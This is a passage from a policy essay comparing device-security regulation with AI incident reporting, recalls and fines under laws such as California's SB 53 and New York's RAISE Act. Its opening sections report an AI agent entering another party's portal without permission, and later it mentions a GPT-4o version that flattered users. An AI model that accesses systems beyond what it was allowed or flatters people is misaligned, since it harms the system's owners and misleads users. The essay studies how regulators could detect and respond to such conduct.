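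Even if the breach happened on June 30 and the government heard about it on September 1, the gap was 63 days, more than four times California's 15-day limit and 21 times New York's 72-hour limit.

Yet probably neither deadline would have applied. New York's law was not in force. California's was, but a breach with minor effects doesn't involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. California's deadline would therefore have applied only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, and entering someone else's portal doesn't by itself meet that condition.

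A report to California might not have helped Australia much, because somebody in California would have had to pass it on. The people running the portal most needed to know, because they could have checked what the agent had read and closed the gap it had used. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to inform users would not solve this, because an agent's victim may have no relationship with its developer, just as Dyn had none with the makers of the cameras used to attack it. An AI law therefore needs a separate duty to tell a system's owner when a model has entered it without permission.

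This duty should apply to the unauthorised entry itself, regardless of the damage. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because a near miss can reveal the same weakness as a crash. OpenAI has disclosed some cases of this kind voluntarily. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). But when disclosure is voluntary, the company decides which cases to publish and when.

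A broad definition of a reportable incident could give the regulator too many trivial reports. Agents that browse the web may make thousands of requests a day for pages they aren't allowed to see, and most websites deny them. A law could require immediate notice when an agent gains access to such a page, and a regular summary of failed attempts.

It also matters when the reporting deadline starts. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that seldom reads its agents' logs could discover a June breach in September and still report it on time. Adding the words "ought to be aware" from the UK's device law would help, because the 15 days would then run from when the developer should have noticed clear signs of a break-in, even if none of its staff did.

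With those changes, the Cyber Resilience Act's timetable would suit AI incidents fairly well. Within 24 hours, the developer would tell the victim and the regulator that an agent had entered a system, for which a short email would be enough. Within 72 hours, it would describe what the agent had accessed and whether the agent could still get in. The final report would explain the cause.

A reporting deadline doesn't help if a developer conceals the incident. OPSS can buy a camera from a shop, and an AI regulator could open an ordinary customer account and test a hosted model without the developer knowing. But the regulator couldn't use that account to examine agents that the developer runs internally. Most of the evidence about those agents is in the developer's logs, which the regulator would need a legal right to inspect. Employees may also know about an incident, and SB 53 protects some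 of them if they report serious dangers.

### Recalling devices and withdrawing models

Device recalls are slow, even for a product that can start a fire. In May 2025, OPSS declared a national incident over more than 103,000 Haier tumble dryers, according to its delivery report. The manufacturer had already begun modifying them, but OPSS judged the repair unsatisfactory and ordered the company to stop the programme and contact its customers. The company then began a revised repair. OPSS scaled down its response in October, while repairs were still under way.

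The owners of those dryers at least had a strong reason to respond, but the owner of a camera in a botnet hardly notices the problem. Many such cameras would probably stay plugged in after a recall. A software update is a much better remedy if the camera can receive one. UK law doesn't impose a general duty to recall insecure devices, and OPSS can order a recall only as a last resort.

Neither remedy works if the manufacturer has disappeared. Qardio, which made connected health monitors, seems to have stopped shipping products in the second half of 2024. Panesar and colleagues cite customer reviews and forum posts suggesting that its website kept taking payments until August 2025.

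A developer can withdraw a hosted model from everyone at once, without any action by its customers. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within days. Withdrawal is harder when people depend on the model. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and so many users complained that it soon restored the old model for paying customers. Most of those users just preferred the old model, but a hospital that used a model to sort urgent referrals could be in serious trouble if it became unavailable overnight.

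A regulator with the power to stop an AI model should therefore also be able to issue more limited orders. It might first require the developer to disconnect an agent from the internet, restore a filter or return to an earlier version, and order the whole model stopped only if these measures were not enough. Developers would need to keep a tested earlier version ready. The European Commission can already order the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, but SB 53 gives California no such power.

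Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. Criminals keep any malicious software it wrote for them, and information that an agent copied from a private system may still be in the developer's records. The regulator may need to order the developer to preserve those records for an investigation, then delete the private data.

A recall of an open-weight model can remove nearly every copy and still achieve very little. If a regulator removed 99% of 100,000 insecure cameras, a botnet built from the remaining 1,000 would have about 1% of its original strength. If the regulator removed 99% of 100,000 copies of a dangerous model, 1,000 people would still have it, and each of them could make as many new copies as they liked.

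In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers. Within about a week, someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. This model was not especially dangerous, but a dangerous one would have spread just as easily.

A regulator could still order the developer and download sites to remove the files, and ask cloud companies not to run the model, though this would deter casual users more than determined criminals. The regulator could also warn likely targets, such as software companies if the model was good at finding flaws. These measures gain some time, but they don't close Gap VIII, because only a decision before publication can keep the weights from spreading.

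### Fines and the chance of getting caught

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). If the UK's device formula applied to a full year of revenue at that level, the maximum fine would be

0.04 × $50 billion = $2 billion

The RAISE Act caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which is 2,000 times smaller. At $50 billion a year in revenue, OpenAI takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes.

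Suppose a developer would gain $20 million by hiding an incident until it had signed a large contract; the figure is invented. If p is the chance that the regulator finds out and F is the fine, hiding the incident pays when

$20 million > p × F

Hiding a failure pays if the fine is $1 million, even when the regulator is certain to find out, but a $2 billion fine makes hiding it unprofitable once the chance of discovery reaches 1%.

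However, regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the likely fine were 1% of it, or $20 million, it would cancel out the gain only if discovery were certain. OPSS's published record contains no PSTI fines, and penalties in its other fields have been far below £10 million. For example, OPSS reports that in November 2024 a court fined the yacht maker Sunseeker £240,000 for timber offences and ordered it to pay about £119,000 more in confiscation and costs.

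The risk of lawsuits, lost customers and fewer government contracts also deters developers from hiding incidents. These losses could far exceed $1 million, but like fines, they depend on somebody finding out about the incident.

The UK's daily penalty would need changing for AI. At £20,000 a day, it could bankrupt a small camera importer within weeks, but it equals only about 0.02% of OpenAI's daily revenue. A daily penalty based on revenue would put similar pressure on both.

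Very large fines can also make companies more secretive, especially if the fines are for the incident itself. An AI law should keep its heaviest penalties for concealment and false reports, and sharply reduce penalties for companies that disclose incidents promptly, which OPSS already treats as a mitigating factor. A developer that reports a minor break-in the next day should expect questions from the regulator, but usually not a fine.

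The regulator can also raise the chance of discovery. There are so few frontier developers that an AI regulator could inspect every developer's incident logs several times a year, whereas OPSS will never be able to examine every camera on sale.
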